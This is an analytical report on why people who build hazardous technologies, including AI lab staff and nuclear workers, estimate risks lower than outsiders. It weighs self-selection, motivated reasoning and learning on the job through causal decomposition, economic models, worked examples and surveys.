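# Why people who build risky technologies estimate the risks low: self-selection versus motivated reasoning

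## The two explanations and what would count as telling them apart

People who build or run a hazardous technology often rate its dangers lower than people outside the field do. Researchers have looked for this pattern in nuclear power, spaceflight and finance and, more recently, among developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They have also studied how entrepreneurs, smokers and climbers judge the risks they have taken on.

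One of the two main explanations is self-selection: people who find a technology frightening mostly avoid working on it, so those who do were less worried from the start. The other is that the work changes their minds through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. Someone whose salary, reputation and friendships depend on a product has reasons to want it to be safe, and may come to believe that it is.

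Both explanations can apply in one company, and even in one person, so the question is how much of the difference each explains. The answer affects how to respond. If the staff were unworried before they arrived, changing how the company pays them will probably not make them worry, though consulting people who would never have applied might give a fuller picture. If the job itself lowers estimates, an employer could record what recruits think before their first day, or have people with no stake in the technology judge the risks. But if the job lowers estimates because the staff see good evidence that others lack, outsiders should lower their own estimates.

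In this report, a builder is someone who develops or operates the technology whose risk is in question. At a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, the people who train the models are clearly builders. Safety researchers at the lab are a borderline case, since their work goes into the product but they may have joined out of worry about AI's risks. A risk estimate is the probability or rating of harm that a person states, which may differ from what the person believes.

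### The estimate that nobody can observe

The simplest way to look for a gap between builders' risk estimates and other people's is a cross-sectional study, which compares different people at one time. Such a study can show that builders give lower estimates, but not why. Angrist and Pischke's *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft chapter of an econometrics textbook, illustrates this general problem with hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had recently spent a night in hospital averaged 2.79, while the other 90,049 averaged 2.07, so the hospital group reported worse health. This is probably because ill people go to hospital, rather than because hospitals make people ill. Measuring the effect of hospitals would require knowing how the same patients would have rated their health had they stayed at home.

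For a builder, the corresponding unknown is the estimate they would have given without the job. Asking builders what they used to think is a poor substitute, because their memories may have changed along with their estimates.

Some notation makes this exact. Give every person two estimates: $R_0$, what the person would say without the job, and $R_1$, what the same person would say with it. Let $W=1$ for builders and $W=0$ for everyone else, and write $E[\cdot]$ for the average over a group. A survey yields $E[R_0 \mid W=0]$ from the outsiders and $E[R_1 \mid W=1]$ from the builders, and the observed gap is the outsiders' average minus the builders'. Subtracting the unobserved average $E[R_0 \mid W=1]$ and adding it back splits the gap in two:

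$$\text{observed gap} = \big(E[R_0 \mid W=0] - E[R_0 \mid W=1]\big) + E[R_0 - R_1 \mid W=1]$$

The difference in the large brackets is the selection effect, the amount by which builders' estimates would be lower than other people's even if none of the builders had taken the job. In the simplest case, it is the gap that existed before they started. The remaining term is the work effect, the average amount by which doing the job lowered the builders' own estimates, whatever the mechanism. It is negative if the job raised their estimates on average. Angrist and Pischke use the same identity in their example of hospital patients, but subtract in the opposite order.

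The identity holds for any group of people, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is right. A gap of 5 points could reflect a selection effect of 5 and no work effect, the reverse, or a selection effect of 8 partly hidden because the job made builders 3 points more worried. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the problem to the one average missing from the data, here $E[R_0 \mid W=1]$. Researchers often try to solve it by comparing builders with outsiders of the same age, training and so on. That works only if no unmeasured trait affects both the choice of career and the estimate, an assumption Ding describes as fundamentally untestable. The assumption is hard to accept here because a general readiness to worry would plausibly affect both, and a survey that records age and degree subject would miss it.

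Random assignment removes the problem. If a lottery decided who got the job, builders and outsiders would have the same $R_0$ on average, so apart from chance differences, the selection effect would be zero and the whole gap would be work effect. Employers don't hire by lottery, but there are natural experiments, in which something close to chance, rather than a researcher, decides who is exposed.

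### A worked example

If a lottery isn't possible, researchers can ask people about the risks before they start working on the technology. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, allows a within-person comparison of one person's answers at different times or in different roles.

Suppose a panel study surveys people before any of them enter the field. Those who later become builders put the chance of some disaster at 7% on average, while those who never join put it at 10%. Some years later, the builders say 4% and the others say 9%.

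| | Before entry | Later, without the job | Later, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 7% | 6% (inferred) | 4% |
| Others | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The gap has grown from 3 points to 5. The builders' estimates fell by 3 points, but the job shouldn't get credit for all of that, because the estimates of people who never joined also fell by 1 point, perhaps because the news was good in those years. If the builders' estimates would also have fallen by 1 point without the job, they would now be at 6%. The selection effect is then 9 − 6 = 3 points and the work effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points, which add up to the later gap of 5.

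The split depends on the 6% figure, which nobody observed. It assumes that both groups' estimates would have moved in parallel, which could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The outsiders' estimate fell by 1 point, which was a tenth of its starting value. If the builders' estimate had also fallen by a tenth without the job, it would be 6.3%, and the split would be 2.7 points from selection and 2.3 from the work. The choice makes little difference with probabilities this small, but it matters more when one group starts at 1% and the other at 30%.

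A worse problem is that people may join because their views are already changing. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) shows how restrictive the parallel trends assumption becomes when people choose based on circumstances that change over time. Suppose an engineer's usual estimate is 9%, and she applies in the month when a reassuring test result has lowered it to 7%. Without the job, her estimate might have drifted back up, so a comparison that starts from 7% understates the job's effect. A comparison can also overstate the effect. If future builders read the technical literature anyway, and that alone would have lowered their estimate to 4%, the job had no effect. Selection then accounts for the full 5-point gap in the later survey, although only 3 points of it existed at the start.

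Even a survey taken before the first day of work may miss people's original views of the risk. Someone who badly wants the job may begin to think better of the technology while waiting for the offer. In the panel data, this would look like selection, although it is motivated reasoning that started early.

"The effect of the work" can also be defined in more than one way. The identity above uses the effect on people who became builders, but one could instead use the effect the job would have had on those who stayed out. As *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) points out for gaps between groups in general, the split changes with the reference outcome. Suppose the outsiders, now at 9%, would have come down only to 8% had they taken the job. The work effect is then 1 point, and selection accounts for the other 4. Both definitions are valid, but they suit different questions.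 A lab that wants to know how its culture affects its own staff needs the effect on builders, while a regulator thinking of seconding sceptics to the lab should care about the effect on people like them.

### Why neither effect settles the question of bias

Neither selection nor the work effect by itself shows whether builders are to blame for their low risk estimates.

Selection can fill a company with people who are sincerely mistaken. In Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay about AI companies, a company must choose between a certain loss of 20% of its market share and a gamble with a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only those who think it low enough to accept, its employees will all sincerely favour the gamble and all be wrong, though none of them has reasoned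 wishfully or changed their mind. Kovarik adds that a hiring policy can drift towards this without anyone planning it.

The essay offers this as a possibility and gives no data. In the comments below it, an OpenAI employee posting as leogao calls selective hiring "very real" and says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. This is one insider's impression, and leogao calls it a guess. Leogao also thinks that most colleagues do not take the prospect of extinction seriously, and that many see their work as just a job. If so, a good part of the workforce may have no settled estimate of the risk that working there could lower, and may make up a number on the spot when surveyed.

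A work effect is a change in a person's risk estimate that comes from doing the work, and motivated reasoning is one possible explanation for it. A closely related one is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with one's conduct, which a person can relieve by changing the belief. An engineer who thinks the plant is dangerous but goes in every morning can resign or decide that the plant is not so dangerous. But at least four other things could also lower the engineer's estimate.

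The most important alternative to these two explanations is learning on the job, where builders change their estimates because of evidence they meet at work. They see the test results, the safeguards and the failures that caused no harm. If that evidence is good, their lower estimates are more accurate, and an impartial outsider who saw the same files would also lower theirs. Learning can also raise estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowledge may raise estimates, but the result fits equally well with worried people choosing to read about safety, so self-selection complicates the evidence about learning too.

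People also take many of their opinions from colleagues, so a newcomer may adopt the local view of a risk without seeing evidence about it or being tempted to underestimate it. Whether this raises or lowers the newcomer's estimate will depend on the team. Leogao describes OpenAI as having roughly doubled in size every year, with recruits from Google or Amazon clustering together and keeping the culture they brought. At such a company, a single figure for "the effect of working there" could average several quite different effects.

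Habituation may also play a part, as people grow less alarmed by a danger after repeated exposure without an accident. A night guard at a chemical works may stop thinking about explosions as completely as the chief engineer does, though the guard has far less at stake in the plant's reputation. People who control a system directly may also rate its danger lower because they feel they would catch a fault in time, and they may or may not be right.

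To distinguish motivated reasoning from the other mechanisms, a study has to vary what people want to be true while holding constant what they know, whom they work with and how long they have done the work. Showing that estimates fell after people took the job is not enough, even with a perfect control group. Economists and psychologists have formal models of belief in which the mechanisms are easier to distinguish than they are in most data.

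### People who leave and people who keep quiet

A gap can also widen without any builder becoming less worried, through selective leaving: the more worried people leave, which lowers the average worry of those who remain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the two companies were racing recklessly to build systems they could not control (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A survey of Anthropic's staff the following week would have missed one of its more worried members. A researcher who compares the average worry of all recruits at entry with that of the people still there five years later will mistake departures like this one for a work effect.

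It is hard to judge how much departures matter from the cases that reach the newspapers. Some people leave for reasons other than a high estimate of the risk. Alex Turner objected to a use of the technology, and left Google DeepMind after the company permitted what Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* calls "killer drones". Other people stay despite a high estimate. Neel Nanda is still a researcher at Google DeepMind, although he puts the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews with current and former lab staff, Nanda would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the risk. For someone who reasons that way, a higher estimate may be a reason to stay.

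The other possibility is that builders say less than they believe. When Coxon's warning appeared, an Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that it was what everyone there had been saying, and that "It's just public-facing now". The New York Times reported the message in a story the Straits Times carried as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. The message shows how far public statements may lag behind private ones, though it cannot establish what a whole staff believes. The identity uses stated risk estimates, so it counts silence that comes with the job as a work effect even when no belief has changed. Anonymous answers, or choices that require builders to give something up, would help reveal this silence.

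Builders may also have motives to overstate the risks. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill everyone. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that some readers took his post for fear marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. In another of the interviews SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. So correcting for what builders leave unsaid could raise or lower their risk estimates.

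### Low compared with what?

Whether an estimate counts as low depends on what it is compared with, usually outsiders' estimates, and the choice of outsiders can reverse the finding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run in May and June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause a major harm event, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median expert said 62%, well above the public's 35% and somewhat below the superforecasters' 70%.

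Some groups of outsiders are unsuitable for comparison with the people who build a technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University who came to hear about the subject. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 50.5% on average, compared with an average of 16.2% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. But people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be representative of outsiders, and the two surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date.

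Independent assessors, who examine the same technology without a stake in it, are in some ways a better standard, but they have also chosen their work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) raises the possibility that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to study them and so become the experts. The evidence is a correlation that is hard to explain otherwise. In one set of forecasts, the third of respondents most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a catastrophe with no evident connection to AI, while the least concerned third gave it 0.01%. If the paper's suggestion is right, part of the gap between the estimates of builders and professional risk experts comes from self-selection among the experts.

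Surveys of AI experts may also include few people who build frontier AI. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine gave a frontier AI company as their workplace. The December 2024 round of a long-running survey of AI researchers probably under-represents frontier labs too, because they now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample, as Portfolio notes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent in that round put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10%. Some builders also give estimates that are not low by ordinary standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Researchers therefore need to show that the gap exists for AI before they use either explanation to account for it.

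The most important comparison is between the estimates and the true rate of harm. When accidents are frequent, researchers can measure that rate by counting them. They can't do this for a disaster that has never happened, so a gap between two groups' estimates doesn't show which group is wrong. An estimate can also be accurate even if people reached it for a bad reason. Suppose that in the worked example the true chance is 3% and the whole 2-point effect of the work is wishful thinking. The builders' estimate of 4% is still closer to the truth than the outsiders' 9%, and closer than the 6% the builders would have given without the job.

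## How each mechanism works in theory

In Kovarik's example, a company's hiring policy filled it with people who sincerely underestimated a risk. This can also happen without an employer choosing anyone, if people make honest errors in estimating the risk and those who underestimate it are more willing to build the technology.

### Selection without bias

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10%, and a large number of equally informed people estimate it. Their errors are random and cancel out, so the average estimate is 10%. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 6% and 14%. Each person is willing to build the technology only if their own estimate is below 5%.

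That cutoff lies 1.25 standard deviations below the average. About 10.6% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so roughly one person in ten builds. The builders' average estimate is

$$10 - 4 \times \frac{\varphi(1.25)}{\Phi(-1.25)} = 10 - 4 \times \frac{0.183}{0.106} \approx 3.1\%$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the share of it below a given point. The people who stay out average 10.8%. The resulting gap of 7.7 points is entirely a selection effect, since nobody has changed their mind. (The normal curve gives 0.6% of people an impossible negative estimate, but counting those as zero only moves the builders' average to 3.2%.)

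The size of the gap depends on how much people disagree. With a standard deviation of 2 points, only about one person in 160 would build, and the builders would average 4.4%. So this kind of selection should matter most for technologies whose risks nobody can measure well. The gap also depends on pay. If employers paid enough that people would accept a risk of up to 8%, then 31% of people would build and their average would rise to 5.4%. Higher pay would attract people who are more worried about the risk, so the builders as a group would look less complacent.

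In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, the economist Van den Steen (2004) gave a more general version of the argument. The agents in his model reason correctly but have different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. Each agent picks the action that seems most likely to succeed. Because agents overrate some actions and underrate others, they are more likely to pick one they overrate. People therefore tend to be too optimistic about whatever they chose, even if they are not too optimistic about their options in general.

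Suppose an engineer picks whichever of several reactor designs looks safest, and each has a true accident risk of 10%. If the engineer's estimates vary independently around 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lower of two estimates will average 7.7% and the lowest of ten will average 3.8%, so picking this way is enough to make the engineer underestimate the chosen design's risk on average. A colleague whose errors are unrelated to the engineer's would on average put that design's risk at 10%.

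Van den Steen shows that the same process leads agents to credit their successes to their own choices, blame their failures on outside causes, and overestimate their control over the outcome. So if builders feel more in control of a system than outsiders think they are, that feeling may not come from experience operating it.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a psychology paper, attributes the same pattern to statistical naivety, meaning that people don't allow for the fact that they have probably overrated the option they like best. Its four studies found this naivety in students and managers. The paper also notes that overoptimism that comes from choosing among noisy estimates should be present before people choose, whereas in theories where people justify their decisions, it appears afterwards.

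### When one builder is enough

For some technologies, the average builder matters less than the most optimistic one. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider $N$ agents, any of whom can launch a project that affects everyone. Each agent's estimate of the project's value is the true value $V^*$ plus an independent random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent launches the project is

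$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

When the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation below zero, a single agent would launch it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent launches it rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. In the earlier example of a 10% risk, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of ten potential developers estimated the risk at below 5%. As the number of agents grows, their average estimate becomes more accurate, but the most favourable estimate is likely to be further from the true value.

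All the agents in this model want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

A rational agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The agent should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea, because the agent's decision only changes the outcome in that case. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Builders who reasoned this way would give higher risk estimates. Those who know that most people disagree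 with them and still don't adjust must either have missed this argument or think their judgement is better than other people's.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects to the proposal that people should hold back when others disagree, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the proposal. This objection to the remedy doesn't affect the statistical result, but that result depends on the average estimate being right. If most people overestimate the dangers of new technologies, the few willing to build them may be closest to the truth.

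If the average estimate is right, builders who entered because their own estimates were low should become more worried as they receive sound evidence. Suppose each builder in the first example receives a second estimate, independent of the first and just as good. The second estimates will average 10%, so builders who give both equal weight will move from 3.1% to 6.5% on average. They may not become more worried if they explain away their failures. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck* (2002) shows how biases of this kind hinder learning.

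### Beliefs that make a job bearable

In standard economic models, nobody has a reason to believe something false, because false beliefs only lead to worse decisions. George Akerlof and William Dickens gave one in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Fear is unpleasant, and a person, such as a worker in a hazardous industry, can reduce it by believing that the danger is small.

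The worker first decides which industry to join. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) describes the model's worker as knowing the real risks at this stage and foreseeing that the job will distort that knowledge. Higher wages make the hazardous job worth taking. Once in the job, the worker comes to underestimate the chance of an accident, which reduces the fear. Later, the worker can buy safety equipment but may turn it down after judging its value by the lower estimate. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) describes the worker's belief as balancing the relief from fear against the harm from such mistakes.

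Suppose an accident would cost a worker the equivalent of $100,000, and its true chance is 5% a year. In the first year, no safety equipment is available, and each percentage point of risk the worker perceives causes $1,000 worth of dread. In the second year, equipment that removes the risk goes on sale for $4,000. A worker who knows the true risk would buy it, because it prevents an expected loss of $5,000.

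Believing that the risk is zero saves the worker $5,000 of dread in the first year. The worker then doesn't buy the equipment in the second year, for a net loss of only $1,000. A worker who believed the risk was just over 4% would still buy the equipment, but would save less than $1,000 of dread, so complete denial leaves the worker better off. If the equipment cost $2,000, denial would cost $3,000 in the second year. The worker would then do best to believe that the risk is just over 2%, which is low enough to relieve most of the dread but high enough to justify buying the equipment.

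In this model, doing the work causes the whole gap in risk estimates between people who take the hazardous job and everyone else. Both groups start out with the same beliefs, so a survey before the first day of work would find no difference. The model also implies that someone can keep a low estimate of the risk while taking sensible precautions, as long as the precautions require little money or effort.

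Akerlof and Dickens concluded that workers in this position need safety legislation, because they will not buy enough protection themselves. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), a commentary from a free-market think tank, replies that legislators and officials experience cognitive dissonance too. If so, moving a decision from builders to a regulator may replace one distorted estimate with another.

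People in dangerous jobs do not usually seem to deny the risk completely. An Econlib article on job safety describes a study of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with the industry's injury rate, from 24% in the safest industries to 100% in the most hazardous ones, such as logging. These workers clearly knew something about the risks, but they could still have underestimated them.

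### Why a small bias costs so little

Brunnermeier and Parker turned the idea into a general theory of belief. People enjoy expecting good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. The "optimal expectations" of the title are the beliefs that give a person the highest average well-being over time, counting both effects. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the process that forms these beliefs as unconscious, and think that people are unaware that their beliefs may be biased.

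Their main result is that some optimism is nearly always worthwhile. Near the best possible decision, a small error makes hardly any difference to the outcome, whereas the pleasure of optimism begins with the first step away from the truth. As a simple illustration, suppose that underestimating a risk by $b$ points brings $b$ units of comfort and costs $0.25b^2$ units through bad decisions:

| Underestimate | Comfort | Cost of bad decisions | Net gain |
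|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 points | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 points | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The best bias is 2 percentage points, so someone facing a true risk of 10% would believe it is 8%. If mistakes were twice as harmful, the best bias would be 1 point. Brunnermeier and Parker say this pattern fits weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds, whose professional predictions are very accurate.

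The theory implies that people will be more biased about the risk of a large disaster than about the risk of a minor injury to themselves. A welder who underestimates the risk of a burn is likely to suffer for it personally. An engineer at a company with thousands of employees who underestimates the chance of a catastrophe gets all the comfort of that belief, but their opinion will probably have very little effect on whether the catastrophe happens.

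Caplin and Leahy use a different cost. In their model, a belief becomes harder to hold the further it departs from what an objective expert would say. For a risk with only two outcomes, disaster and no disaster, their assumptions lead to a simple rule:

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{-\theta D}$$

Here $p$ is the expert's probability of disaster and $\hat{p}$ is the builder's. $D$ is how much better off the builder would be without a disaster, and $\theta$ measures how easily wishes sway the builder's beliefs. If the last factor is one half, the builder halves the odds of disaster. An expert estimate of 1% becomes 0.5%, 10% becomes 5.3%, and 50% becomes 33%. The shift in percentage points is largest in the middle of the range, which fits Caplin and Leahy's conclusion that wishful thinking is strongest when the outcome is uncertain and much depends on it. If $D$ doubles,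 the factor falls to one quarter and 10% becomes 2.7%.

A stake can bias a risk estimate or make it more accurate, depending on the kind of stake. Shares that would become worthless after an accident give their owner a motive to believe that no accident will happen. A bonus for accurate forecasts gives the forecaster a motive to get the estimate right. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers have to vary the first kind of stake while holding the second constant.

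Taking a job can increase a person's stake in the technology being safe. In *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz 2008), people's beliefs depend on how they would fare under each outcome, and their choices affect how they would fare. Someone who takes a job at a nuclear company then has more to lose from an accident, so they may come to think one less likely, which makes the job easier to justify. The model also allows for pessimists, who would come to think an accident more likely.

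### How denial spreads in an organisation

These models describe one person at a time, but builders mostly work in groups. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members share a project and all receive the same news about it. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop work, or ignore it and carry on. Members who ignore it feel less gloomy until the outcome arrives, but they waste effort on a poor project.

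Whether denial spreads depends on how it affects other people. If bad news means only that the project will bring in less than the group had hoped, colleagues who carry on regardless are still producing something useful, so the news is less painful to accept. But if bad news means that the project is doing damage, anyone who accepts it must also accept that their colleagues are making things worse. The more people are in denial, the worse the truth becomes, and the more tempting it is for everyone else to ignore it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

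The same group can then settle into either general realism or general denial. Let $q$ be the chance of good news, $\theta_H$ the project's value in the good case, $\theta_L$ its value in the bad case, and $1-\alpha$ the share of a member's payoff that depends on what colleagues do. Both outcomes are possible, for some strength of feeling about the future, when

$$(1-q)(\theta_H - \theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

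If good news has an 80% chance, and the project is worth 1 in the good case and −1 in the bad case, both outcomes become possible once more than 40% of each member's payoff depends on colleagues. Two companies with the same technology and the same evidence could therefore hold very different views of the risk.

Staff also tend to adopt their managers' realism or denial if the managers' decisions affect them much more than their own decisions affect the managers. Bénabou expects denial to be worst among people who cannot easily leave, and in ventures with new and complex technology, where things usually go well but there is a small chance of disaster. Worse news may make such a group more realistic, but if its members' fates are closely linked, it can also push a realistic group into denial.

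In Bénabou's model, unlike in ordinary conformity, people in a group don't learn from one another, because they all saw the same news, and they gain nothing from merely agreeing. Under some conditions, people who would never deny the bad news when working alone would always deny it in a group. An experiment that gave isolated volunteers a stake in some outcome would then find no bias, although the bias would appear in a company. When Bénabou wrote, there was little direct evidence for motivated reasoning in groups. It came mainly from case studies and official inquiries, and no one had formally studied such reasoning at the level of a whole firm or market.

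### Why optimists go where optimism is easy

Selection and motivated reasoning can also reinforce each other. *Entrepreneurship*, a study of the self-employed by Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, restates a 1996 argument by David de Meza and Clive Southey. An optimist who overestimates the rewards of self-employment and paid work by the same amount will make the same choice as a realist. Optimists will favour self-employment only if it is easier to be optimistic about, which it may well be. Someone planning a business feels in control of it and has little to contradict their hopes, whereas the salary in an ordinary job is written in the contract.

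The argument also applies to risk. Suppose an engineer is choosing between a job at an old type of power station and one at an experimental type. The old type's accident record limits how far an optimist can underestimate its risk, but the experimental type has no record, so an optimist can assume it will be safe. The optimist will therefore find the experimental station more attractive than a realist would, and could easily become even more optimistic after starting work there. Dawson and colleagues found both parts of this pattern among the British self-employed, who were unusually optimistic before they became self-employed and grew more so afterwards.

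The remedies for self-selection and motivated reasoning overlap when the job lowers optimists' risk estimates more than realists'. Suppose realists put a risk at 10% and would say 9% after some years in the job, while optimists start at 7% and come down to 4%. If only optimists join, the gap between builders and realists outside the field is 6 points, with 3 due to selection and 3 to the work. Hiring realists instead would remove 5 of those points, including 2 of the 3 attributed to the work. Preventing the job from changing anyone's mind would remove 3 points. These reductions add up to 8 points, more than the whole gap, because both include the 2 extra points by which the job lowers optimists' estimates.

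### How learning differs from wishful thinking

Learning on the job can lower estimates too, but a person who learns without bias should also raise their estimate after bad news. Suppose a new operator thinks a plant is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The operator's estimate for the first year is therefore 5.5%. After five years without an accident, the 1% figure looks more plausible, and the estimate should fall to 4.4%. If there is an accident in the first year, the estimate should rise to 9.2%.

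The operator expects its risk estimate to fall slightly in most years and rise sharply in a few, with an average expected change of zero. If builders started with accurate views and then learned without bias, their estimates should not fall on average across a large number of technologies. But unbiased learning would produce a steady decline in builders' estimates for technologies that have not yet had a disaster, so a researcher who looks only at those will mostly see small falls. Outsiders can count the quiet years too, so learning should widen the gap between builders' and outsiders' estimates only if builders have evidence that outsiders lack or don't use.

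*Mindful Economics*, a review by Bénabou and Tirole (2016), describes motivated reasoners as people who give proper weight to good news but too little to bad news. A motivated operator would lower their estimate to 4.4% after five quiet years, like anyone else, but might raise it to only 7% after an accident. The review also lists three signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from ordinary mistakes: the errors suit the person who makes them, education and analytical skill do not reliably protect against them, and challenging the belief makes the person angry. An unbiased learner would welcome the extra information. Anger is weak evidence of motivated reasoning in a dispute about a technology's safety, though, since people also get angry when they are right and feel ignored.

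People who learn rationally can still misjudge their own ability. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) studies people who learn about their ability from results that also depend on their effort. They can remain underconfident on average, or overconfident if greater effort makes the results variable enough. An experienced builder's misplaced confidence is therefore not proof of wishful thinking.

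### What to look for

The table shows what to expect if each mechanism acted alone. "Ordinary" means about the same as in comparable people outside the field.

| | Selection | Motivated reasoning | Learning on the job | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Already low | Ordinary, unless the person already badly wants the job | Ordinary | Motivated reasoning and learning |
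| After entry | No further fall; a rise if evidence corrects early errors | A fall, even without new evidence | A change in either direction as evidence arrives; usually a slow fall if there are no accidents | Motivated reasoning and learning, if the evidence is reassuring |
| After leaving | Still low | A rise as the stake disappears | No change, because the person keeps the evidence | Selection and learning |
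| As the personal stake grows | No change in the same person; higher pay may attract more worried recruits | A further fall | No change | Selection and learning, for the same person |
| For unrelated risks | Low if builders are general optimists; ordinary if they misjudged only this technology | Ordinary | Ordinary | All three, unless builders are general optimists |

No single row separates all three explanations, but the rows for estimates before entry and after leaving can do so together. If estimates are low at both points, selection is the likely explanation. If they start out ordinary and fall during the job, a recovery after leaving suggests motivated reasoning, but if they stay low, the person has probably learned something. A study that ends while people are still employed cannot distinguish these last two patterns.

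People who leave a company may still have motives to believe its technology is safe. A former engineer, for example, may own shares, have friends there and take pride in what they built. Someone who resigned in protest has the opposite motive, because a high estimate of the risk helps justify giving up the salary.

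## Surveys comparing experts, workers and the public in older risky fields

Most studies of people in hazardous work are cross-sectional, so they give no direct evidence of whether a gap in risk ratings came from selection or from doing the work. They can still show how builders rate hazards outside their own field and whether ratings vary with employer or years of service.

### Nuclear experts and the public

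Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991), compared 1,011 scientists with 1,098 members of the public in Colorado and New Mexico. Both groups used a five-point scale to rate the risk of four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently. For transport, 65% of the public saw "extreme" or "a lot" of risk, compared with 28% of the scientists. The scientists' ratings were lower by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, depending on the stage, a large gap. But the two groups differed by only 0.3 standard deviations on how critical it was for the government to reduce the risks of radioactive waste.

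Most of these scientists were probably not builders, since they belonged to a general scientific society and included biologists and medical researchers. The survey also covered 98 state legislators, who presumably knew much less about radiation. Of the legislators, 27% saw a lot of risk or extreme risk in transport, almost the same share as among the scientists. The figure was 37% for members of business associations and 71% for members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. So people can rate nuclear risks low without having built or studied anything nuclear, and political outlook may account for part of the gap.

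People who work in the nuclear industry also rate its risks low. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, a Finnish survey of 428 employees, found that they considered nuclear plants safer and a serious accident less likely than the general public did. In *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) asked people at a meeting of the American Nuclear Society questions from a national survey. The answers suggested that the attendees' views were very different from the public's. But people who attend such meetings are probably more committed to nuclear power than the average employee.

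In Sweden, experts and the public disagreed mostly about whether the danger of nuclear waste could be contained. In *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste*, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1997) asked 138 nuclear experts and several samples of the public how long waste stays dangerous and how deep in the bedrock a repository should be. The experts thought high-level waste, mostly used fuel, would be dangerous for about 20,000 years, ten times the public's estimate, yet they wanted a shallower repository. Since they accepted that the material is hazardous, their confidence must have been in the methods of managing it. They may have had that confidence because they understood the engineering, or because it was their own work.

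Trust in managers may also affect how workers judge risk. In *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), a study of 428 nuclear plant workers, those who trusted top management more also thought nuclear power safer. If they all worked at one plant, as the Finnish employees did, they had the same top managers, so real differences in safety can't explain much of this correlation. Workers may have adopted the views of managers they trusted, or more contented workers may have given favourable answers to both sets of questions.

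### Doubts about the gap

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They concluded that little evidence showed experts judging risks differently from other people, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts differed from the public in social and demographic traits known to affect how people rate risks.

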